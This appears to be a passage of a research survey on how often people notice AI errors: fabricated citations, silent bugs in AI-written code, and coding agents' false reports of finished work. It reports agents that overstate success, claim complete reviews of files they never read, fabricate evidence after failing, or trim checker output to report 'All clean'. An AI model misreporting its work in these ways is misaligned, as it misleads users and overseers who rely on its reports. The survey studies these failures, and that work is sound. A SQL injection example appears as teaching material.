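None of these audits measures how often reviewers detect fabrications, because they leave out the fabrications reviewers caught and the papers reviewers rejected. Authors can also add references after review, so reviewers may never have seen some of the fabrications. Sakai and colleagues partly addressed this by examining submissions authors had chosen to make public. In the submission round for EMNLP 2025, 24.3% of these submissions contained a reference that their software could not match, compared with 18.8% of the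 papers the conference published. The difference suggests some filtering, but only about a sixth of submissions were public, and most of the unmatched references in published papers turned out to be real.

Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they check few citations. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203. The interviewees checked only selected citations, usually those behind a paper's main claims, and tended to skip background references. In the survey, 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking. Of the 188 respondents who consult reviewer guidelines, about half said the guidelines did not mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen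 detailed instructions. Fewer than 5% of those invited completed the survey, so the respondents may care more about citations than most reviewers do.

Skipping most references can also be a reasonable way for reviewers to save time. The papers Xu and colleagues audited had about 39 references each, and GPTZero found fabrications in roughly 1% of NeurIPS papers. At those rates, a reviewer who looked up every reference would run about 3,900 searches to find one affected paper.

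Authors and reviewers have another chance to find fabricated citations when a preprint goes to a journal, but most remain. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there. This is the most direct measure of how many the journal stage removes, because it tracks the same papers. It doesn't show who removed the other 14.7%, or whether anyone noticed that they were fabricated. It also excludes papers that no journal accepted, so it misses manuscripts that were rejected over their references and never published.

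That omission may explain why Grounded AI, a company that screens references, gives a more favourable picture. In the *Nature* feature *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published work. They infer from this that publishers catch a large proportion before publication. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom repair the references in those they accept. The company also compared different sets of papers, and journals may have rejected some of the manuscripts for unrelated reasons.

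Publishers rarely correct published papers that contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit. However, many of those papers were recent, and some publishers may not yet have known about the problem.

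### Why fabricated references look real

AI systems often assemble a reference from parts of real ones. Naddaf and Quill examine an example from an experiment reported in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025). The reference is to a supposed 2022 review of single-session mental health interventions. Its first author does study that subject and has published with both listed co-authors. The journal is real, and the volume and page numbers are plausible for the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to the article, begins like others from the same journal but leads nowhere.

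A reader who only asks whether such a reference looks right will probably accept it. Checking only that its link opens may not expose the fabrication either, because Ansari found references whose identifiers led to a real paper with different authors and a different title. The presence of a link is also poor evidence that a reference is real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Walters and Wilder, in which 18% of the fabricated references had links but only 5% of the real ones did.

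Partly correct entries are even harder to notice, because a title search finds a real work. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues classed as fabricated, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One listed a real paper on AI code generation under the names of three prominent researchers in the field, none of whom had written it. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have counted all 17 as genuine. Whether they should count as fabricated depends partly on the definition, since the work exists and a reader can find it. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as genuine only if both the title and the authors closely matched a real publication.

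Fabricated references are also starting to contaminate the databases that people use to check them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. Sakai and colleagues traced a citation of one non-existent conference paper to a Google Scholar entry that other authors had also cited. An author who looks up that title will find the entry and can copy it believing that the paper exists. Because sources like these can contain errors, it is risky to blame every false reference on the author's use of AI. Sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' audit cited a well-known work under the same wrong title, possibly because the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website, gives that title.

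### A missing experiment and new screening

An experiment could measure how often reviewers notice fabricated citations by giving them manuscripts with a few false references, leaving references out of the instructions, and counting how many they report. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have done this. The closest was a test of AI systems, described in WHSLA's *Misinformation in artificial intelligence tools* (2026), a post on a health librarians' blog. Researchers posted two preprints about an invented disease to see whether AI systems would cite them in health advice. The preprints contained clues that they were fake, including thanks to someone at Starfleet Academy. AI systems cited them anyway, and so did a few peer-reviewed papers, which treated them as genuine. But the preprints were real documents, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the fraud. The test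 also gives no detection rate, because nobody counted the authors and reviewers who noticed the fraud.

Some venues no longer rely on reviewers to find fabrications. For ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a fabrication, though they would not say how many. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software to screen submissions to all the journals it owns, and the publisher Frontiers uses its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. One editor of a political economy journal checks references by hand after software flags them. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions because of fake references.

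Screening still needs people because it raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, which a team of 16 spent about a month checking. Only 739 were invalid, including 136 that cited real works but had serious errors in the details. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of their 464 initial candidates. False alarms often come from unusual formatting, journals that the databases do not cover and errors in the databases themselves. Asking a chatbot to judge the references cannot replace looking them up. One model Xu and colleagues tested caught all 50 invalid citations but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

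Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, so their survival rates can't show how much the newer screening has helped. Screening before review should catch many entirely invented works without taking any of the reviewers' time. It will catch fewer partly correct entries unless the software compares the authors, journal and year as well as the title.

### Real works that do not support the claim

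A reference can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because the cited work exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than fabrication and harder to detect. Their audit and the conference audits exclude it, so a fall in fabricated citations would not show that references had become reliable. For example, an AI tool that searches the web might invent fewer titles but still cite real papers for claims they do not support.

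To catch such an error, somebody has to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it. In Fang and colleagues' survey, 63.1% of reviewers said they struggled to find the exact statement, 43.3% mentioned unfamiliarity with the subject and 40.4% could not always access the paper.

Human authors made this mistake long before AI, and reviewers missed it. Fang and colleagues recount the history of a short 1980 letter that reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citing works mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

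## How often do programmers notice wrong code?

Code is easier to check than most AI output, because a programmer can run it and see what happens. But a silent error produces no error message, so somebody has to notice that the result is wrong or insecure. No published study appears to have measured how often professionals notice these errors in everyday work. In experiments, reviewers accepted some wrong code even when judging it was their only task. Records from real projects show what programmers reject, so they can't be used to count the errors that programmers miss.

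### Where a code error can surface

A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Users may see the finished program crash or give a strange answer. A programmer can also find an error by reading the code, and a security scanner can find one by searching for patterns known to be dangerous.

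The invented Python function below looks up a customer's orders in a shop's database. It has an error that the first three of these checks miss.

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Python compiles and runs the function without an error. A test that looks up ana@example.com and expects her two orders passes, and customers who use the shop see the right orders. But the function copies whatever a visitor types straight into the database command. If somebody enters `x' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the command ends with `WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Because `'1'='1'` is always true, the database returns every customer's orders.

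Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. A reader who knows the pattern can spot it, and security scanners look for it. The fix is to send the address separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data.

A scanner can't find every silent error. If the shop had wanted the function to leave out cancelled orders, the repaired code would still be wrong, and only someone who knew what the shop wanted could tell. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who found most bugs in AI code easy to identify. The hard ones involved misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked unusual cases. *Unreliable in Practice?* adds that AI-written code often lacks basic input checks, a weakness that may have no effect under normal conditions.

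### What people catch in experiments

Reviewers missed errors in code long before AI wrote any of it. On many software projects, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the main code. Code review has no standard detection rate to use as a baseline, because the rate depends on which errors the code contains and how long the reviewer spends. In the spreadsheet experiment described earlier, people working alone found 37% of planted errors on average. Spreadsheets are not program code, so this gives only a rough idea of how many errors a lone code reviewer would find.

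There is better evidence on what reviewers comment on, and most of their comments are not about bugs. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an analysis by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues reviewers found affected how easy the code would be to maintain, and only 23% were faults in what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, sampled 8,639 review discussions from open-source projects, and an AI model judged that only 865 identified a bug. They also traced 689 later bug reports to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. These bugs had got past review and may have been harder to see, since the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of such bugs, compared with 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught.

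Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs containing 48 planted issues in total. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT reported more minor issues than those who worked unaided, but not a larger number of serious ones.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older experiment, the best known on programmers who use AI. Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. This shows that confidence can be misplaced, but not how many faults the participants noticed. The assistant, from 2022, was also much weaker than current ones.

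In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as human-written or AI-written made no clear difference.

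Other evidence on labels is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues in which 28 students inspected and repaired AI-written code. Telling the students where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved some results. This study measured something different from Singh and colleagues' study, since repairing code takes more engagement than accepting or rejecting a revision with one click. Some of Singh and colleagues' participants may also have noticed a problem and accepted the revision anyway.

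The largest study of beginners is *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students on an introductory course used AI to write short programs. Whenever the AI produced a correct solution, the software tried to replace it with one containing a small bug, such as a sorting loop that started in the wrong place. Students usually had to repair the code themselves to finish the task. They were more likely to edit the code directly after a planted bug than after an error caused by their own instructions to the AI, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed.

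But students could see which test had failed, and the software used only bugs that made a test fail. The study therefore measures how students repair errors they already know about, not whether they would notice an error that no test caught.

People who can't program have to rely on the AI's description of what its code does. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals explanations of eight AI-written data analyses. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who did best received a bonus. Even so, the group did not consistently notice any of the flaws. When a task asked about prices from $800 to $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Nobody objected when the AI looked for ways to maximise sales but considered only levels of advertising and other factors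 that the company had already tried.

Several of these flaws could be noticed without technical knowledge. Most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks left out holidays, although marketing professionals know that holidays matter. Participants also reported flaws that weren't real, including a complaint that more data should go to testing a model than to training it. In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clear steps, and eight of nine participants noticed the pricing flaw. When each step also listed technical alternatives, only four of nine did. The samples are small, but the participants had been warned and paid to look for flaws, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

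None of these experiments gave the same silent errors to beginners and professionals, so their results can't show how much better professionals are at noticing them.

### What reviewers do on real projects

Programmers say they are stricter with AI code than with human code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked them the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% trusted AI pull requests less at first, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

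Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. Rahman and colleagues cite research on code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, over about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

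Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers get used to approving agents' code and inspect it less. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell during the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. But the agents also received updates during those months, and better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from reviewers who read every line carefully. The records don't include a measure of how many faults the code contained, so they can't show whether reviewers became less careful or the agents improved.

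Final decisions on pull requests are also hard to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, and merged most of both kinds without revision. Yu and colleagues' approval rates are much lower because they count individual reviews, many of which only leave comments. The main reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests had to do with the project, such as another developer having already made the change. Reviewers therefore didn't necessarily find faults in the 16.2% that projects didn't accept.

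### What programmers keep and reject

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the richest record of everyday work with coding agents. The collection contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers chose to record and share their work. It includes what the developer asked for, what the agent did, and which lines ended up in a *commit*, a saved change to the project.

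In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. The table compares them with the other sessions.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that users committed | Security findings per 1,000 committed lines |
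|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, over 99% | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A turn is one user request and the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5% of turns, for a total of 50.2%. These figures cover only sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which supplied about 69% of the data.

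Both figures are shares of all turns, not just of the turns in which the agent made an error, so neither is a detection rate. Corrections also include cases where users changed their minds, for example by deciding to skip the tests after all. The AI model that labelled messages as pushback or not agreed with human experts on only 79% of 100 test cases.

Pushback was about as common in vibe coding sessions as in others, so people who let the agent write everything were still paying attention, though perhaps more to what the program did than to the code. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps had one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%. Errors on a screen are easy to see, although people also have more opinions about how a screen should look. Someone watching only the running program would not see a flaw like the one in the shop's order search.

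#### Better code or less scrutiny?

Across all sessions with agent-written code, 59.4% of the agents' lines reached a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of their own work. In vibe coding sessions the share was 65.0%, but Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher share could reflect either better output or less scrutiny by users.

An acceptance rate doesn't show how often programmers notice wrong code. Suppose two programmers each receive 100 pieces of agent code and keep 65. The first receives 35 faulty pieces and rejects them all. The second receives 60 faulty pieces, notices and rejects 35, and keeps the other 25. Their acceptance rates are identical, but only the second programmer has added faulty code to the project.

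The same uncertainty affects changes over time. The share of agents' lines that survived rose from 44.3% in the first data release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in September. Agents probably improved in those months, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and the new users may have had different habits. Both figures may be too high, since a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may never commit the session record.

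The security figures are a closer measure of missed errors because they cover flaws that remained in the code people committed. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a security scanner, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines. This was about 3.8 times the rate in sessions where humans wrote all the committed code, and 3.2 times the rate where humans and agents both wrote it.

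These findings are pattern matches that nobody has confirmed as exploitable flaws. A third of them come from a single rule, which flags automated scripts that refer to an outside tool by a label, because the tool's owner could later attach that label to different code. The gap may therefore depend partly on what people asked agents to build. As with fabricated citations in finished papers, a higher rate could mean that the agent wrote more flaws, not that users noticed a smaller share of them.

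### Why running the agent again may not expose an error

A programmer who doubts a fix can ask the agent to solve the problem again and compare the results. This works well if errors are random, because a second attempt will often turn out differently, but badly if the agent misreads the problem the same way each time.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested how often that happens, using 50 real bugs from five Python projects. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems with tests that show whether a fix works. Four AI models each tried to fix each bug five times, starting afresh each time, for a total of 250 runs per model.

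| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed the tests | Bugs with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 failed all five attempts on 19 of the 50 bugs. If every run had had the same 44% chance of success, it would have done so on only about three. For nearly every bug, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so rerunning it after a wrong fix would usually have produced another wrong fix. Newer models have replaced all four, so the failure rates are out of date, but a model that fails less often can still repeat its errors.

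Mehta also compared the wrong fixes with one another. GPT-5's five wrong fixes for the same bug scored 0.85 on average for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.53 for fixes to unrelated bugs. Their overlap in text was 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. Mehta concludes that the agent rebuilds the same wrong fix each time.

The similarity between fixes is weak evidence that they are wrong for the same reason. Two fixes for the same bug tend to change the same part of the program, so they will resemble each other more than fixes for unrelated bugs do. A text overlap of 0.27 is also well short of identical. The repeated test failures are stronger evidence that running the agent again would not have helped.

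Differences between runs are not a reliable warning sign either. Claude solved the most bugs, but its fixes across all 50 also varied the most from run to run. When Mehta gave the agents bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix, every model still edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. A programmer who took each new edit as proof of an error would have many false alarms.

Trying a different model sometimes helps. For 16 of the bugs, only one of the four models gave five wrong fixes, so a second model might have exposed those errors. But for eight of the bugs, no model gave a correct fix on any run, and the overlap Mehta reports implies that Llama 4 also failed repeatedly on about 17 of the 19 bugs where GPT-5 did.

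Asking the agent to write its own test first didn't raise GPT-5's success rate (44.4% before, 44.0% after), but the number of bugs with five wrong fixes fell from 19 to 16. An agent that has misunderstood the problem can write a test that checks for the wrong behaviour. Mehta could identify the failures because the benchmark included independent tests, which programmers often lack when they ask an agent to fix something new.

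### The missing detection rate

SWE-chat's records could help researchers measure how often professionals notice silent errors, because the records include both the agent's code and the version the developer committed. Experts could look for errors in a random sample of the agent's code and check which ones the developer fixed, though developers also delete some faulty lines for other reasons.

Bugs that surface after merging could put an upper limit on the share of bugs that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 30 bugs in a set of AI-written pull requests and users report 20 more over the following year. The reviewers then caught at most 60% of the bugs, and less if some are still undiscovered.

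## How often do users notice false reports of finished work?

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it did. Audits suggest that these reports often falsely claim that work is finished, but nobody has measured how often users notice. In the closest experiment, people working with a coding agent fixed 39% of the silent errors that researchers had planted in its code. When they missed an error, they were usually confident about the work.

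### Why users rely on the report

An agent may open dozens of files and run as many commands during one task, and few users follow every step. Yang and colleagues, who audited the work reports of coding agents, note that developers often hand over a task and come back to a report. Agents that resume the work in a later session also rely on records of what has already been done, so a false claim that the user misses may never be checked again.

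In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described difficulty reviewing the code their agents wrote. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Colleagues who review a change later also depend on the agent's account of it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that agents write their own descriptions of the changes they submit, and that reviewers use these to learn a change's purpose and scope.

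Agents that operate a web browser raise the same problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology firm as they gave such an agent several tasks. The agent kept a step-by-step log, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Reading the log didn't always help. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order and believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, although there were only two.

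### A push to the wrong place

In the case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong place. The case shows how such a mistake can be discovered. An outside contributor to a software project usually works on a personal copy, called a fork, and opens a pull request from there. In this case, the pull request conflicted with the project's main code, and the user asked an agent to resolve the conflict.

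The agent merged the two versions, and the tests passed. But it uploaded the merged code to a new branch in the main project. The pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's fork, so the upload didn't change it.

The user noticed because the pull request's page still showed the conflicts. When the user questioned the report, the agent uploaded the work again under the branch name it expected, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It connected to the fork, uploaded the merged code there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. Nothing in the original report would have exposed the mistake, and the passing tests made the report more convincing.

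### What false reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into four kinds. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next try. |
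| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, although its tests had not singled out that component. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. |

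These claims come from the catalogue of cases that users challenged, so the claims that users missed may be different. Users are likely to notice that an agent has overstated its success when they try the product, but a faulty explanation may never cause a visible problem.

### How common false reports are

In Yang and colleagues' random sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

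This doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks were unfinished. Some of the errors were minor, such as a wrong count of files, and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. On the other hand, the annotators could not settle every claim and counted only the problems they could establish. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies.

A controlled test produced higher rates. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents built on twelve AI models reviewed collections of files. The test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every collection was small enough for every model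 to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the record of each run. They counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection. This measure is generous, because an agent that searches for "refund" and sees one such line gets credit for the whole file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had seen fewer than half of the lines.

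Even by this measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge then compared the agent's reports in each run with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents therefore gave misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. The rate among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

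Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four errors in each collection. This let them test whether the unread files mattered.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files out and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

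Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted errors, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted errors when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed the most errors, but their users at least knew that someone still had to check those files.

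Agents covered more files when asked to split the work among several helper agents, but their reports were no more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. Still, the tasks were feasible, and the instructions didn't encourage the agents to lie. Anthropic and OpenAI now also look for false claims in their own tests.

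Some agents also invent evidence for their false reports. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied runs by older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks done by typing commands. In 26% of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent claimed a result and supplied fake evidence for it. The researchers also marked the point in each run after which the agent never recovered. In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after that point, which suggests that it was usually a response to failure and not the cause.

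A user who reads a report of success needs to know how often such reports are false, and the 26% figure doesn't measure that. The study also included 610 successful runs. If all of those and the roughly 308 failed runs with fabrications ended with a report of success, about a third of the success reports were false. The share would be higher if other failed runs mistakenly claimed success without faking evidence.

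False reports also appear in the papers that research agents write about their experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, whose creators found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. The paper also warns that most evidence on research agents comes from expert review or a single AI judge, and that no known study has compared these verdicts claim by claim with independent human ones.

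### What developers object to

The largest collection of false reports that users noticed comes from Tang and colleagues' study of pushback in 20,574 coding sessions. An AI model read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. After filtering, 16,118 episodes of pushback remained.

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, a share that grew over the period. Typically, the agent said that a feature, upload or test had succeeded and the developer replied that it had failed. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent wrongly reported that it had met a condition the developer had set explicitly. Breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The other failures were faulty code (17.82%), a wrong diagnosis of the technical problem (11.56%), unrequested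 extra work (10.20%) and badly formed commands (2.87%). An episode could involve more than one kind of failure.

Tang and colleagues could tell how the problem was resolved for only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The method undercounts self-corrections because it usually records no episode when an agent corrects a mistake before the developer objects.

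### Why the two studies don't give a detection rate

It is tempting to divide the false reports that developers challenged by the false reports that exist. 22.58% of 16,118 episodes is about 3,640, or 0.177 per session. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37.24% of reports, and

0.177 / 0.3724 ≈ 48%.

Developers objected about 18 times per 100 sessions, and 37.2% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give a detection rate, because one is a number per session and the other is a share of reports. The division would suggest that developers notice about half of all false reports. But if each session contained ten reports, 100 sessions would contain about 372 reports with a false or unsupported claim and only about 18 objections, a detection rate of 5%. Objections also don't match reports one to one, since a report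 can contain several false claims and a developer can object to just one of them.

Silent corrections cause an error in the other direction. A developer who sees that an agent has uploaded work to the wrong branch may move it to the right one without complaining, and Tang and colleagues' count leaves such cases out. If three developers fixed the problem silently for every one who complained, the 5% would become 19%.

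The studies also counted different things. Yang and colleagues included claims that went beyond the evidence, and developers have little reason to object when such a claim turns out to be true. Their sample came entirely from SWE-chat, whereas most of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from another collection that goes back to 2024. Changing the assumed numbers of reports per session or silent corrections would not remove these differences.

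Asking users how many false reports they have seen doesn't show how often they notice them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract 6,623 accounts of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. Of these failures, 10.3% were agents misreporting their own actions. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure they had encountered. Their answers covered only 14 of the study's 23 kinds of failure. How often users recalled a kind of failure unprompted had no clear relation to how many recognised it from a written example.

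Participants also tended to expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated false reports of completed actions, among other failures, as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often people notice false reports. People who miss every false report they receive may sincerely believe they have never received one.

### The closest experiments

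In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error but passed all the required tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants recognised the error in at least 30 of 71 such tasks with a usable result, and handed in corrected code in 28 (39%). They fixed 10 of 36 errors (28%) in the first round. The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had done, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. The first-round rate may be closer to ordinary use, where users don't usually find out what they missed.

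In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests, but they often chose the wrong check. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges minus refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the program would give a balance of $50 instead of zero.

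In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the error but didn't realise what it meant. For 79% of the unfixed errors with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The experiment planted errors in the code rather than in the agent's reports about its work, so it tests detection of false reports only indirectly. The 39% figure depends heavily on the choice of errors, since participants fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

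Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something closer to a final report in their second study, where 12 people judged whether a browser agent's finished answers were right. They recognized wrong answers as wrong between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work, although each layout also came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants knew they were supposed to judge the answers, so the results are weak evidence about users who accept a report without checking it.

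### A study that would measure detection

Yang and colleagues' random sample provides 162 reports with known problems, which could serve as the denominator of a detection rate. To find the numerator, researchers could follow each false claim and record whether the user questioned it, fixed the problem without comment or carried on as if it were true. They would need the chat, later versions of the code and ideally a short interview with the user. They should also continue after the session ends, because users will notice some false claims days later.

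The existing sample of 162 reports is large enough for a rough answer. If users had noticed the problem in 30% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

Researchers could also experiment by secretly falsifying a small share of an agent's closing reports, for example by listing a file as changed when the agent never changed it. They would have to count false alarms as well as detections.

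### What noticing costs

A user who notices a false report still has to get the problem fixed. Yang and colleagues studied what happened after users challenged false or unsupported claims. Resolving a challenge took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. In a tenth of cases, the agent spent more than 32 minutes.

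Those minutes cover the agent's responses and commands, but not the time users spent reading and thinking before they replied. They also include some work the agent should have done in the first place, so the false report accounts for only part of the time.

Even a small error can take several steps to fix. One user asked why a list of pending tasks had jumped from 6 to 14. The agent had added four tasks, so the correct total was 10. The agent recounted the tasks and corrected the project's records, and the correction then went through a pull request before it reached the user's copy.

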